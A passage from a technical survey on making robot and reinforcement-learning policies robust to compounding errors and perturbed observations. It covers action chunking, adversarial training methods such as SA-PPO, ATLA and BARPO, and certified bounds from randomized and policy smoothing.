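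A simplified version of their argument shows why this helps. Let $e$ be the policy's largest action error on the expert's path, $D$ the largest mismatch in the derivative, and $\Gamma$ the greatest distance between the two paths. For small deviations, the action error on the policy's own path is at most about $e + D\Gamma$. If the expert's loop is stable and turns an action error into a deviation at most $g$ times as large, then

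$$\Gamma \le g\,(e + D\,\Gamma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Gamma \le \frac{g\,e}{1 - gD} \quad \text{if } gD < 1 .$$

With $g = 5$, $e = 0.01$ and $D = 0.1$, the policy stays within 0.1 of the expert's path. At $D = 0.2$ there is no longer a bound, however accurate the policy's actions are on that path. This is the same small-gain condition as before, except that the policy's error, rather than the sensor's, grows with the deviation.

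The guarantee depends on how well the expert recovers from errors. Matching the expert's actions is enough if small action errors cause disproportionately small deviations, but the policy may have to match second or higher derivatives if the deviations are disproportionately large.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on simulated walkers, with trained neural networks as experts. Matching first derivatives worked almost as well as DAgger or better. In DAgger, a method from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, the expert also provides actions for the states the learner reaches. Derivatives are easy to compute for a neural network, but a human demonstrator can't supply them directly.

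### Executing several actions per reading

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies that need no derivatives. One is *action chunking*, executing several actions per query, as many VLAs do.

While a chunk runs, the policy receives no new readings, so its reactions cannot amplify an error. If the system is stable without feedback, deviations shrink in the meantime. For example, if each new query could enlarge a deviation fivefold and the system shrinks it by 10% per step, the deviation shrinks overall with chunks of 16 steps. For sufficiently long chunks, Zhang and colleagues prove that the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The proof also assumes that the policy's chunks are consistent with some stable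 system, which need not be the real one.

Many robot arms roughly meet the stability requirement because the policy outputs target positions and a low-level controller moves the arm toward them. On a difficult tool-hanging task from robomimic, executing longer chunks of actions greatly improved success, while predicting longer chunks without executing them helped little. Chunking severely hurt performance on the simulated Half-Cheetah, which lacks this kind of stability.

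*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the theorem's assumption that errors fade on 12 manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action and replaying the rest. On the tool-hanging task, the deviation clearly shrank over 24 steps in only 1.4% of states and clearly grew in 25% to 31%. It typically rose in the first few steps and then levelled off. When the policy chose a new action at every step, the growth often disappeared, but the deviation rarely shrank. Chunking can thus work well on a task where errors do not fade as the theorem assumes.

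Compounding error may be only part of the explanation. In Park and Levine's simulations, policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while policies that chose chunks of 25 actions worked. But a policy that chose a new action at every step based on a randomly delayed state also did fairly well. A demonstrator's movement follows a plan that can't be fully inferred from the current state, and both chunks and delayed readings may help a policy stick to one plan. When Park and Levine removed this dependence on a plan from the demonstrations, chunking still helped, but less.

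Chunking does not remove a constant offset, because every new query contains the same error. Malili's policies carried out eight actions per query, and many still fully followed the offset.

### Adding noise that moves the robot

The second remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyse is to disturb the robot during some demonstrations. The robot executes the expert's command plus random noise, and the recording pairs each state with the action the expert intended. The demonstrations then include small deviations and the expert's corrections. In the two-system example, this noise would push $x_1$ away from zero and reveal the missing response.

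The noise enters through the actions, as the policy's own mistakes do, so it pushes the state furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow most. It therefore doesn't have to push the state equally in every direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert keeps the system stable and both the expert and the physics are smooth, the execution error grows at most in proportion to the task's length, even in systems that are unstable without control.

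The proof uses equal parts noisy and noise-free demonstrations, because noisy ones alone would shift the recorded path away from the one the policy has to follow. The recorded actions must also be the ones the expert intended, without the added noise. On Half-Cheetah, training on the noisy actions failed badly, while training on the intended ones worked about as well as methods that repeatedly collect new data from the expert.

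Noise in the commands has almost the opposite effect to Malili's noise. Malili changed the reading but not the object's position or the recorded action, which taught the policy to give the reading less weight. Command noise moves the robot, and the expert's next action corrects for that movement, so the policy learns to respond to what it observes. That should help it recover from a brief false reading. But if the readings had a constant offset, the same policy would follow them closely and steer to the wrong place.

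## Which training methods make policies withstand perturbed observations?

*Adversarial training* means attacking the policy while it trains, so that it learns from false readings. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, but for control policies it can be worse than no defence. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated Hopper during half of its training steps. The finished policy's lowest return under five attacks was 42, compared with 733 for an undefended policy. Its *clean return*, the return without an attack, was only 174, compared with 3,168 for the undefended policy, so it had barely learned to hop. When they attacked it at every training step, the clean return fell to 6.

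A reinforcement learning policy produces its own training data, whereas a classifier receives the same training images whatever it answers. If false readings make the Hopper fall within a few steps, the policy never experiences successful hopping to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, even large errors do little harm, because neighbouring positions lead to similar outcomes. On the bridge, the same errors can make crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains.

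Adversarial training can also fail because its attack is too weak. The critic-based attack, for example, does little harm to some PPO policies. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, a Hopper policy trained against a critic-based attack learned its task, earning a return of 2,755 without attack. But its worst return under a stronger set of attacks was 291, less than half the undefended policy's 636.

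### Penalising changes in the action

The 2020 paper's own method, SA-PPO, lets the policy collect its training data with accurate readings. It discourages sensitivity to false ones through a penalty:

1. Run the current policy without an attack and store the states it visits.
2. For each stored state, search the permitted readings for the one that changes the policy's average action $\mu$ the most.
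3. Add the squared size of that change to the ordinary PPO loss, with a weight $\kappa$.
4. Adjust the network to lower the total, and repeat.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the policy's exploration noise. The MAD attack maximises the same quantity, so SA-PPO prepares a policy for MAD in particular.

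Step 2 is hard because the change in the action is at its minimum, zero, at the true reading. The gradient there is also zero, so it gives the search no direction. Zhang and colleagues solved this in two ways. One adds random noise to the gradient steps. The other, *convex relaxation*, computes an upper bound on the change by following the range of possible values through each layer of the network. The bound covers every permitted reading, but using it may penalise changes that none of those readings could cause.

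With the noisy search, the Hopper's return rose from 733 to 1,403 under the worst attack and from 3,168 to 3,523 without an attack. The simulated humanoid improved far more, from 884 to 6,074 under the worst attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 without one. These tests did not yet include attacks that learn a strategy for the whole episode.

SA-DQN applies the idea to policies that estimate a value $Q$ for each of a few actions and choose the action with the highest value. It penalises the network if a false reading could bring another action's value close to or above that of the preferred action. In Pong, under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, it raised the score from −21 to 21, the lowest and highest possible.

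But some changes of action are harmless. RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced, weights each possible mistake by its cost. For every alternative action $y$ to the chosen action $a$, its penalty is

$$\Delta_y \cdot \max\!\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + \tfrac12 \Delta_y\big), \qquad \Delta_y = \max\!\big(0,\,Q(a) - Q(y)\big),$$

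where the bars mark the highest and lowest values that the network could output for any permitted reading. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10 but a false reading could lower its estimate to 8. An alternative worth 9.8 that could rise to 11 adds a penalty of only 0.62, because taking it would hardly matter. An alternative worth 2 that could rise to 9 adds a penalty of 40.

The full loss is a weighted average of this penalty and the ordinary loss, so the designer can set the balance between clean and attacked performance. In RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues trained with a budget of 1/255 and then attacked with 5/255. RADIAL-RL scored 23,820, compared with 3,350 for SA-DQN. They also tested a PPO version on game levels the policy had not encountered in training. In Fruitbot, it matched ordinary PPO without an attack, at about 26 points. Under a 5/255 attack, it scored 25.8, while ordinary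 PPO fell to 8.5.

All these penalties apply to single decisions. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the limitation with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A policy on that route can hit the bomb even if false readings barely change its actions, because a tiny deviation is enough. The penalty doesn't favor the other route, and increasing it doesn't solve the problem. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tried increasing values of the penalty weight $\kappa$, and none matched the robustness of a policy trained against a learned adversary. At the largest value, the clean return fell to 1,436.

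### Training against an adversary that also learns

*Alternating training with learned adversaries*, or ATLA, is the method from that 2021 paper. It trains two networks in turn:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the policy on the adversary's false readings, and update the policy to earn more reward.
2. Hold the policy fixed, run both again, and update the adversary to reduce the policy's reward.
3. Repeat until training ends.

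The adversary starts out untrained, so its attacks are presumably weak at first and get stronger as the policy improves. This may be why learning doesn't collapse as it does in plain adversarial training.

With ATLA, a policy can learn to choose a safer route because training exposes it to the long-run consequences of attacks. ATLA does not directly make the network less sensitive to changes in its input, and reducing that sensitivity matters more when the state contains many numbers. On Ant, whose state contains 111 numbers, ATLA alone reached a worst return of 33, while SA-PPO reached 2,511. The best results came from combining ATLA with a penalty like SA-PPO's and a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier readings.

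PA-AD, the planned attack with a director and an actor, appeared soon afterward. The table shows each defence's lowest return before and after PA-AD appeared. The last column shows the lowest return under five attacks for PA-ATLA, which trains the policy against PA-AD instead of the original adversary.

| Task | SA-PPO, earlier attacks | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA with memory and penalty, earlier attacks | ATLA with memory and penalty, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, lowest |
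|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 2,986 |

On Ant, the new attack removed nearly all the robustness measured in earlier tests. PA-ATLA did better, but it may have partly specialised against the adversary it trained with. On Hopper, PA-AD lowered its return only to 2,521, while the older SA-RL attack lowered it to 1,529. Liang and colleagues also saw a Walker2d trained this way hop on one leg, which they thought might be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

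Training two networks roughly doubles the number of simulation steps. ATLA also needs fresh data, because the adversary has to learn from the current policy's behaviour, which keeps changing. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) develops a form of alternating training for algorithms that reuse stored experience.

### Estimating the attacked return directly

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, trains no adversary. Instead, it trains a second critic $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the return under the worst possible attack. For each stored step from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the method

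1. uses convex relaxation to find the range of actions that some false reading of $s_{t+1}$ could make the policy take,
2. finds the action in that range with the lowest estimated value, and
3. moves the critic's estimate toward

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, a).$$

The critic in the Robust Sarsa attack estimates returns as if all later readings will be accurate. The critic described here takes the minimum again at every later step, so its estimate covers an attack on the whole trajectory. If computed exactly, this estimate would be a lower bound on the return under attack, because the range in step 1 may include actions that no reading can trigger. In practice the critic is a neural network with its own errors, so the bound is not guaranteed.

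The policy then learns actions that score well with both critics. WocaR-RL also adds a penalty for changes in action, weighted by the gap between the best and worst action values in each state. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the paddle.

On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL needed half as many training steps as ATLA. The Walker2d agent it trained learned to stabilize itself by lowering its body, which is more natural than hopping on one leg. In the Atari game BankHeist, SA-DQN, RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL all scored between 1,176 and 1,214 under a step-by-step attack with a budget of 3/255. Under PA-AD with the same budget, they scored 489, 508 and 754 respectively, so they would have looked almost equally robust if tested with only the simpler attack.

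### Weakening the adversary during training

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* examines the purest form of the idea, in which the policy trains to maximise its return under the strongest adversary. The earlier comparison showed that this makes policies much more robust but cuts their clean return, from 5,381 to 1,709 on Ant.

The paper attributes this to the path that training takes. Suppose a slow shuffle has a return of 1,500 with or without an attack, and a fast, sturdy gait would have a return of 4,000 either way. Every gait in between gets 2,500 without an attack but only 500 with one. Ordinary training can move from the shuffle to the intermediate gaits because the return rises. In training against the strongest adversary, the same move lowers the return from 1,500 to 500, so the policy keeps shuffling. The paper proves that in some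 tasks the robust policies form separate groups, joined only through a single policy, so small improvements can hardly lead from one group to the other.

BARPO, the paper's remedy, uses an adversary that tries to change the policy's action distribution as much as possible, regardless of the effect on return. This is essentially a step-by-step attack like MAD. Some of the changes it causes are harmless, so the fragile policies between two robust ones lose less return and training can pass through them. Unlike in SA-PPO, the policy learns to earn reward while acting on the false readings. BARPO also mixes in the ordinary training objective, which the paper calls guidance.

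The table gives each method's clean return, followed by its lowest return under six attacks.

| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

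BARPO's worst return is higher than that of any other method compared on every task, although its lead on Hopper is negligible. Its policies were trained against a simple adversary, yet they withstood planned attacks better than policies trained against the strongest adversary. The comparison excludes ATLA and every other method with memory.

The guidance and the weaker adversary have different effects. Adding guidance to training against the strongest adversary brought Ant's clean return back up to 5,390 but lowered its worst return from 1,648 to 1,185. Then replacing the strongest adversary with the weaker one raised the worst return to 2,825 and lowered the clean return by 7%.

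Scores from different papers are hard to combine. SA-PPO's return on Ant under PA-AD is −1,296 in the earlier table and 2,355 in this one, with the same budget. Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR-RL's worst return on Walker2d was 20% above PA-ATLA's, which would put it near 2,700 if PA-ATLA scored as in the earlier table, but it was 1,064 in the 2026 test. Training results vary a lot by chance, and researchers may also have tuned their attacks differently. The 2026 paper reports the median of 17 trained policies per method, which guards against chance variation but not against differences in tuning.

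### Attacks that leave the task solvable

BARPO changes what the adversary aims for. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, instead changes the size of each perturbation according to how dangerous the current state is. An attack is *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* if a policy that has adapted to it could still earn

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

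where $Q_{\text{clean}}$ and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ are the best achievable returns without an attack and under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 60 within reach. It can therefore be strong on open ground but has to be mild on the bridge.

Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a large task, so the method trains a critic to predict the return for each perturbation size. At each step it tries 40 candidate sizes and finds the largest that preserves enough return. It then draws the actual size at random around that limit, so the critic also learns about much smaller and larger attacks. An ordinary gradient attack determines the direction of the perturbation.

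A lower $\alpha$ also makes the policy more cautious. Roughly, a safer route becomes preferable once its gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss in clean return. This threshold is 1.5 times the loss at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.43 times at $\alpha = 0.3$. But if the attacker's overall budget is so large that the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, the best policy is the same with or without a reward-preserving attack. The policy then learns to recover from errors but not to avoid the bridge.

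One study continued training a finished HalfCheetah policy for 30 million steps. Policies trained with one fixed perturbation size withstood attacks of that size but not much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range of attack sizes. The new method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than random sizes at every attack size and without an attack. The main test covers one task, with three training runs per setting. It uses the same gradient attack for training and testing, so it doesn't show whether these policies would withstand a planned attack.

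### Does robustness have to cost clean return?

Li and colleagues argue that robustness does not require a loss of clean return. If their consistency assumption holds, any such loss is a failure of training. The BARPO results partly support this, since they show that much of the clean return lost by training against the strongest adversary was avoidable. ATLA with memory and a penalty also kept clean return within 14% of the undefended policy's on all four tasks.

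BARPO's results still show a trade-off on Walker2d. Without guidance, its clean return was about 4,270 and its worst return about 3,470. Guidance raised the clean return to 4,732 but lowered the worst return to 2,699. On Hopper and Ant, guidance improved both.

The opposing view is that protection sometimes requires a safety margin, which lowers reward. A car that may be misreading its speed has to drive more slowly to be sure of staying under a limit. In a simulated car task, Fan and colleagues found that policies trained with FO-COPS drove more slowly than the standard policy and earned returns of 721 to 794 without attack, compared with 853. They never broke a safety limit at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy.

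Adversarial training helped mainly against random errors. On another car task, it reduced the safety cost under random errors from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the cost under the learned attack was still 65 to 72. In a drone task, the cost under that attack was still 108 to 259. Where adversarial training reduced the cost under attack, the return on unperturbed observations also fell, from 1,137 to 553 in the drone task.

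Each view is probably right about some tasks. The performance loss should shrink as training methods improve if the permitted errors can't hide anything that matters, as when a few pixels change slightly. Some loss will remain if the errors can hide how close the machine is to a limit. For the MuJoCo walkers, nobody knows the best achievable combination of clean and attacked return, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap better training could close. In the small Freeway game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved almost exactly, even the best policy with memory earned less under attack than it could have earned without an attack.

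### Cleaning the observation before acting

Other defences leave the policy unchanged and try to repair its input. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, lists defences that clip or coarsen the readings, average them over time, or try to detect malicious readings before they reach the policy. It concludes that no defence is effective against all attacks.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines several of these cleaning steps. One adds a little random noise to mask the perturbation. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal readings, to bring an altered reading closer to normal. A third keeps only the dominant features of the reading. The paper tests them against the fast gradient sign method, which is a weak test because that attack does not plan ahead. An attacker who knows about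 the cleaning step can also adapt to it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that more advanced attacks broke 13 published defences for image classifiers.

Diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step, are better at cleaning perturbed observations. They account for the success against large perturbations that *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports, but they are more vulnerable to changes that look realistic.

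Averaging readings over time can destabilize the feedback loop, a drawback that an open-loop test would not reveal. Averaging seven readings of a fixed quantity reduces independent noise by a factor of about 2.6, but when the state is changing, the average lags it by about three steps. In the earlier one-dimensional system, $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with $k = 0.5$, the loop is stable when the policy acts on the average of the last six readings but unstable with seven, even if every reading is accurate. A policy that trains with memory can learn to allow for such delays, since it also has a record of the actions it has taken in the meantime.

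## What can be proved about a policy's next action and its total reward?

On the simulated Ant, SA-PPO's worst return was 2,511 until the PA-AD attack lowered it to −1,296. A *certificate* would have ruled out such a surprise, because it is a proved bound on what any perturbation within a stated budget can do, including perturbations that nobody has invented yet. Some certificates cover the policy's next action, and others cover the total reward of an episode.

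### Bounds on a single action

A program can certify an action with convex relaxation, the layer-by-layer bounds that SA-PPO uses in training. Suppose the reading is a single number $x$, nominally 1 but off by up to 0.1. One unit of the network computes $2x - 1$ and another computes $3 - 2x$, so each output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action's value is the sum of the two, the program puts it between 1.6 and 2.4. The sum is 2 for every $x$, but the program bounds each unit separately and so doesn't account for the cancellation. A second action with a fixed value of 1.7 is always worse, but the program can't prove it because its lower bound for the first action is only 1.6. Such bounds are valid but loose, and they tend to get looser with every layer.

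CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How introduced in 2019, uses linear approximations that preserve many such cancellations. At each step it computes the lowest value each action could have if the true state lies within $\epsilon$ of the reading, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If speeding up looks worth 10 but could be worth only 2, while braking looks worth 8 and is worth at least 7, the policy brakes. Kumar and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the network's own estimate of the return, which may be wrong. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested CARRL only on balancing a pole and on a simple highway simulator, because CARRL's bounds are practical only for small inputs.

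After training, a tester can run a similar check on SA-DQN, whose training loss penalises near-ties between actions. At each step, the tester computes whether the preferred action keeps the highest value for every permitted reading. The share of steps that pass is the *action certification rate*.

*Randomized smoothing* gives action certificates for large networks without analysing their layers. Wu and colleagues make many noisy copies of each reading, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number. They average each action's value over the copies and take the action with the highest average. Two similar readings have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so these averages can't change abruptly. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no error with an l2 length below

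$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

can change the action. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. An error of length $\ell$ can lower $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ by at most $\ell$ and raise $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ by at most $\ell$, which explains the division by two. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the *certified radius* $r$ is about 0.013. More noise increases the factor in front but also pulls the averages together, so there is a best amount of noise for each policy.

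On Freeway, with pixel values between 0 and 1, agents trained with SA-DQN reached radii above 2.0 at $\sigma = 4$, and agents trained with RADIAL-RL reached 1.6 at $\sigma = 1$. Neither lost much clean return. Noise of four times the brightness range should make a single image almost unreadable, so these agents may rely very little on the screen. That can work in Freeway because a fixed sequence of moves can be the best policy. In Pong, the suitable range of $\sigma$ for nearly all the training methods was only 0.01 to 0.03.

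The averaging is also slow. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per step, which took two to nine seconds. A humanoid that chooses 50 actions a second would have to use far fewer copies, so the certificate would have to allow for a larger sampling error.

### One uncertified action

If a certificate covers every action in an episode, an attacker can't change the trajectory. The first action is the same as without the attack, so the second state is the same too, given the same random events in the environment. This repeats at every later step, so the tester only has to certify the states on the undisturbed trajectory.

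Suppose the certificate covers 99% of 1,000 decisions. An attacker may be able to change one of the other ten actions. If that happens, the agent enters states the tester never checked, and the certificates for the remaining steps of the original trajectory no longer apply to its situation. Long episodes make complete coverage unlikely. If each of the 1,000 steps had an independent 99% chance of passing, only about one episode in 23,000 would pass at every step.

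A low certification rate can also make a policy look more fragile than it is. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found small certified radii when the ball was flying toward the opponent and large ones when it was approaching the agent's paddle. The radius depends on the gap in value between the two best actions, which is small when the choice between them hardly matters. Many uncertified actions are therefore ones that an attacker would gain little by changing. A proof can take this into account only if the certificate covers the reward.

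### Searching through the changed actions

One way to do that is to visit the states that an attack could lead to. Wu and colleagues' search algorithm, CROP-LORE, starts from a fixed state in a deterministic simulator:

1. Compute which actions the smoothed policy could take under a per-step l2 budget of $\epsilon$. This uses the same formula for the radius, with each lower-ranked action in place of the second best.
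2. Run the simulator once for each possible action, and repeat from every new state until the episode ends.
3. Record the lowest total reward among all the resulting trajectories. This is the certified reward.
4. Raise $\epsilon$ to the next value at which some further action becomes possible, and extend the search.

The search covers attackers who adapt, since it follows every sequence of actions that any attacker could cause. But the number of sequences grows quickly, and twenty uncertain steps with two possible actions each allow about a million. Wu and colleagues removed negative rewards so that the program could abandon a branch once its reward reached the lowest total found so far. Even so, some searches took four to five days. The searches covered 200 steps in the Atari games and only ten in the pole-balancing and highway tasks.

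The table gives some certified rewards for Freeway. The last column shows the result at the same budget with more noise.

| Training method | Per-step budget | Certified reward | With more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 0.001 | 3 ($\sigma = 0.005$) | 1 (large $\sigma$) |
| RADIAL-RL | 1.2 | 2 ($\sigma = 0.75$) | 1 ($\sigma = 1$) |
| RADIAL-RL | 1.5 | 1 ($\sigma = 1.5$) | 0 ($\sigma = 4$) |

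Over a wide range of budgets, the certified reward equalled the reward under an actual attack, so no better bound was possible in those cases. In Pong, the search certified a reward above zero only for small budgets.

The guarantee is statistical, because the program estimates each average from random samples. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error at each state and give the overall confidence as $0.95^N$, where $N$ is the number of states at which an attack could succeed. They expect $N$ to be small in practice, but with 20 such states the confidence is only 36%. Raising it to 95% would require more certainty at each state, which would widen the sampling margin by only about 40%.

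### Noise over a whole episode

*Policy smoothing*, the method of Kumar and colleagues, certifies the total reward without following individual actions. The agent adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to each reading and acts on the result, which takes almost no extra computation. The attacker has a total l2 budget $B$ for the episode. Take any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as earning a total reward of at least 900. If the noisy agent achieves it with probability at least $p$ when there is no attack, then under any attack within the budget it still achieves it with probability at least

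$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The same formula was already known for image classifiers, but the proof does not carry over directly. The classifier proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around the original image with the cloud around the attacked one. Both clouds have the same round shape, so their overlap depends only on the distance between their centres.

The classifier proof extends to a whole episode, treated as one long reading, if the attacker fixes every perturbation in advance. But an attacker who watches the agent's first action learns something about the noise in the first reading, and might then push the second reading up if that noise was positive and down if it was negative. The distribution of noisy episodes is then no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the proof fails.

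Kumar and colleagues repair it by replacing the attacker, step by step, with a simpler one who is at least as harmful in the worst case:

1. An attacker who acts at random has no advantage over one who doesn't. Some sequence of random draws does at least as much harm as the average, so the attacker can always use that sequence.
2. The attacker spends whatever remains of the budget at the end.
3. Take the last two perturbations and hold everything before them fixed. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so only their combined length matters. Errors of 0.3 and 0.4 can do no more harm than a single error of 0.5 at the earlier step.
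4. Repeat this merging backward through the episode until the whole budget falls on one number in the first reading.

This last attacker acts only once and has nothing to adapt to, so the classifier calculation applies again. At each stage, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, gives the worst possible outcome.

The argument means that no attacker in any task can do more damage than one who spends everything on the first reading does in the worst possible task. That strategy isn't necessarily best for real attackers, and in Pong it might achieve nothing. Kumar and colleagues also construct a worst-case task. It lasts one step, and the agent earns the reward only if the first number in its noisy reading is below a threshold. Shifting that number by $B$ lowers the probability of success to exactly the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without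 assuming something about the task or the policy.

### How the guarantee shrinks with time

Suppose the noisy agent succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$, the noise has $\sigma = 0.2$, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.01 in l2 norm. Over $T$ steps the total budget is $B = 0.01\sqrt{T}$. For 1,000 steps this is 0.316, so $B/\sigma$ is 1.58. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the guaranteed probability of success is $\Phi(2.33 - 1.58) = \Phi(0.75)$, or about 0.77. The table shows other values of $T$ with the same $p$.

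| Steps | Total budget $B$ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

At 50 steps a second, the guarantee drops below one half after about 43 seconds.

The formula does not account for how the system moves, so it holds even in a chaotic loop but gives no better guarantee for a loop that quickly corrects its errors. Kumar and colleagues found this problem with full games of Pong, which end when one player has scored 21 goals. An error in one rally has little effect on the next, but the certificate has to allow for a single error that spoils every later rally, so it gave no useful guarantee for the full game.

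The certificates were stronger on shorter tasks. In a version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically after about 100 steps, and in a pole-balancing task of up to 200 steps, the noisy agents' guaranteed average reward exceeded the measured reward of undefended agents under an actual attack. Kumar and colleagues also certified a 250-step version of Freeway and the Mountain Car task, in which a car has 999 steps to climb a hill and the action is continuous. A certificate that the action stays exactly the same is useless in Mountain Car, because almost any change in the reading alters a continuous action slightly.

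An attack designed for the noisy agents did much less damage than the certificates allow. The bound may be pessimistic for these tasks, or the attack may have been weak, since even an attacker who knows the policy can't predict the next noise draw.

*CROP* contains a closely related bound on percentiles of the return. In the 1,000-step example, the median return under attack is at least the sixth percentile of the return without an attack. Wu and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover attackers who adapt, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem leads to the same formula for adaptive attackers, so the bound holds for them too.

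### From probabilities to an average return

Applying the formula at many thresholds gives a bound on the average return. In pole balancing, the agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so its average return is the sum, over all 200 steps, of the probability that the pole is still up. Kumar and colleagues bound each probability and add the results.

Estimating the probabilities from 10,000 episodes limits the guarantee however well the agent performs. Even if all 10,000 succeed, the tester can't set $p$ to 1. With 95% confidence, a method for a single threshold gives a lower bound on $p$ of about 0.9997, and a common inequality that covers all thresholds at once gives about 0.986. The guaranteed probability then falls to one half at budgets of $3.4\sigma$ and $2.2\sigma$ respectively.

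Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the average return without using thresholds. They treat an attack as something that changes the distribution of noisy episodes from $P$ to some other distribution $Q$. The budget limits how different the two can be, so the method looks for the lowest average return among all distributions that are close enough:

$$\min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{return}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(Q \,\|\, P) \le \epsilon_D ,$$

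where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions and $\epsilon_D$ is the largest difference that an attack within the budget can cause. This is a convex problem, and an equivalent version has only two unknown numbers. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose these numbers and another 10,000 to compute a bound with 99% confidence. A poor choice makes the bound looser but not invalid.

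They compared their method with policy smoothing on pole balancing and Freeway under l2 budgets, using the same confidence level for both. Their method gave higher certificates, mainly at large budgets and especially on Freeway, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

The improvement probably comes from the treatment of sampling error. Kumar and colleagues' one-step game also works for graded returns, if the agent earns more when the first number in its noisy reading is lower. Shifting that number then lowers the probability of passing each return threshold to exactly its bound. So with unlimited episodes, no method that uses only the distribution of noisy returns could prove a higher average return than policy smoothing does. With 10,000 episodes, the allowance for sampling error matters most at large budgets, where the gains appeared.

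ReCePS also covers l1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the absolute changes. For these it compares distributions by their total variation distance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives this distance as $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$. With $B = 0.316$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ the distance is 0.57, so for a policy with a success probability of 0.99, the guarantee under attack is only 0.42. The ordinary l2 certificate guarantees 0.77 against the same attacks, which it covers because an error's l2 length never exceeds its l1 length.

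### Training for a higher certificate

All of these methods certify whatever policy they receive. The usual preparation is to train the policy with the same noise that it will face in use, which doesn't directly aim at a high certificate. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, start from the per-step radius, which grows with the gap between the values of the two best actions. Their training loss adds a penalty

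$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; \eta - [Q(a_1) - Q(a_2)]\big)$$

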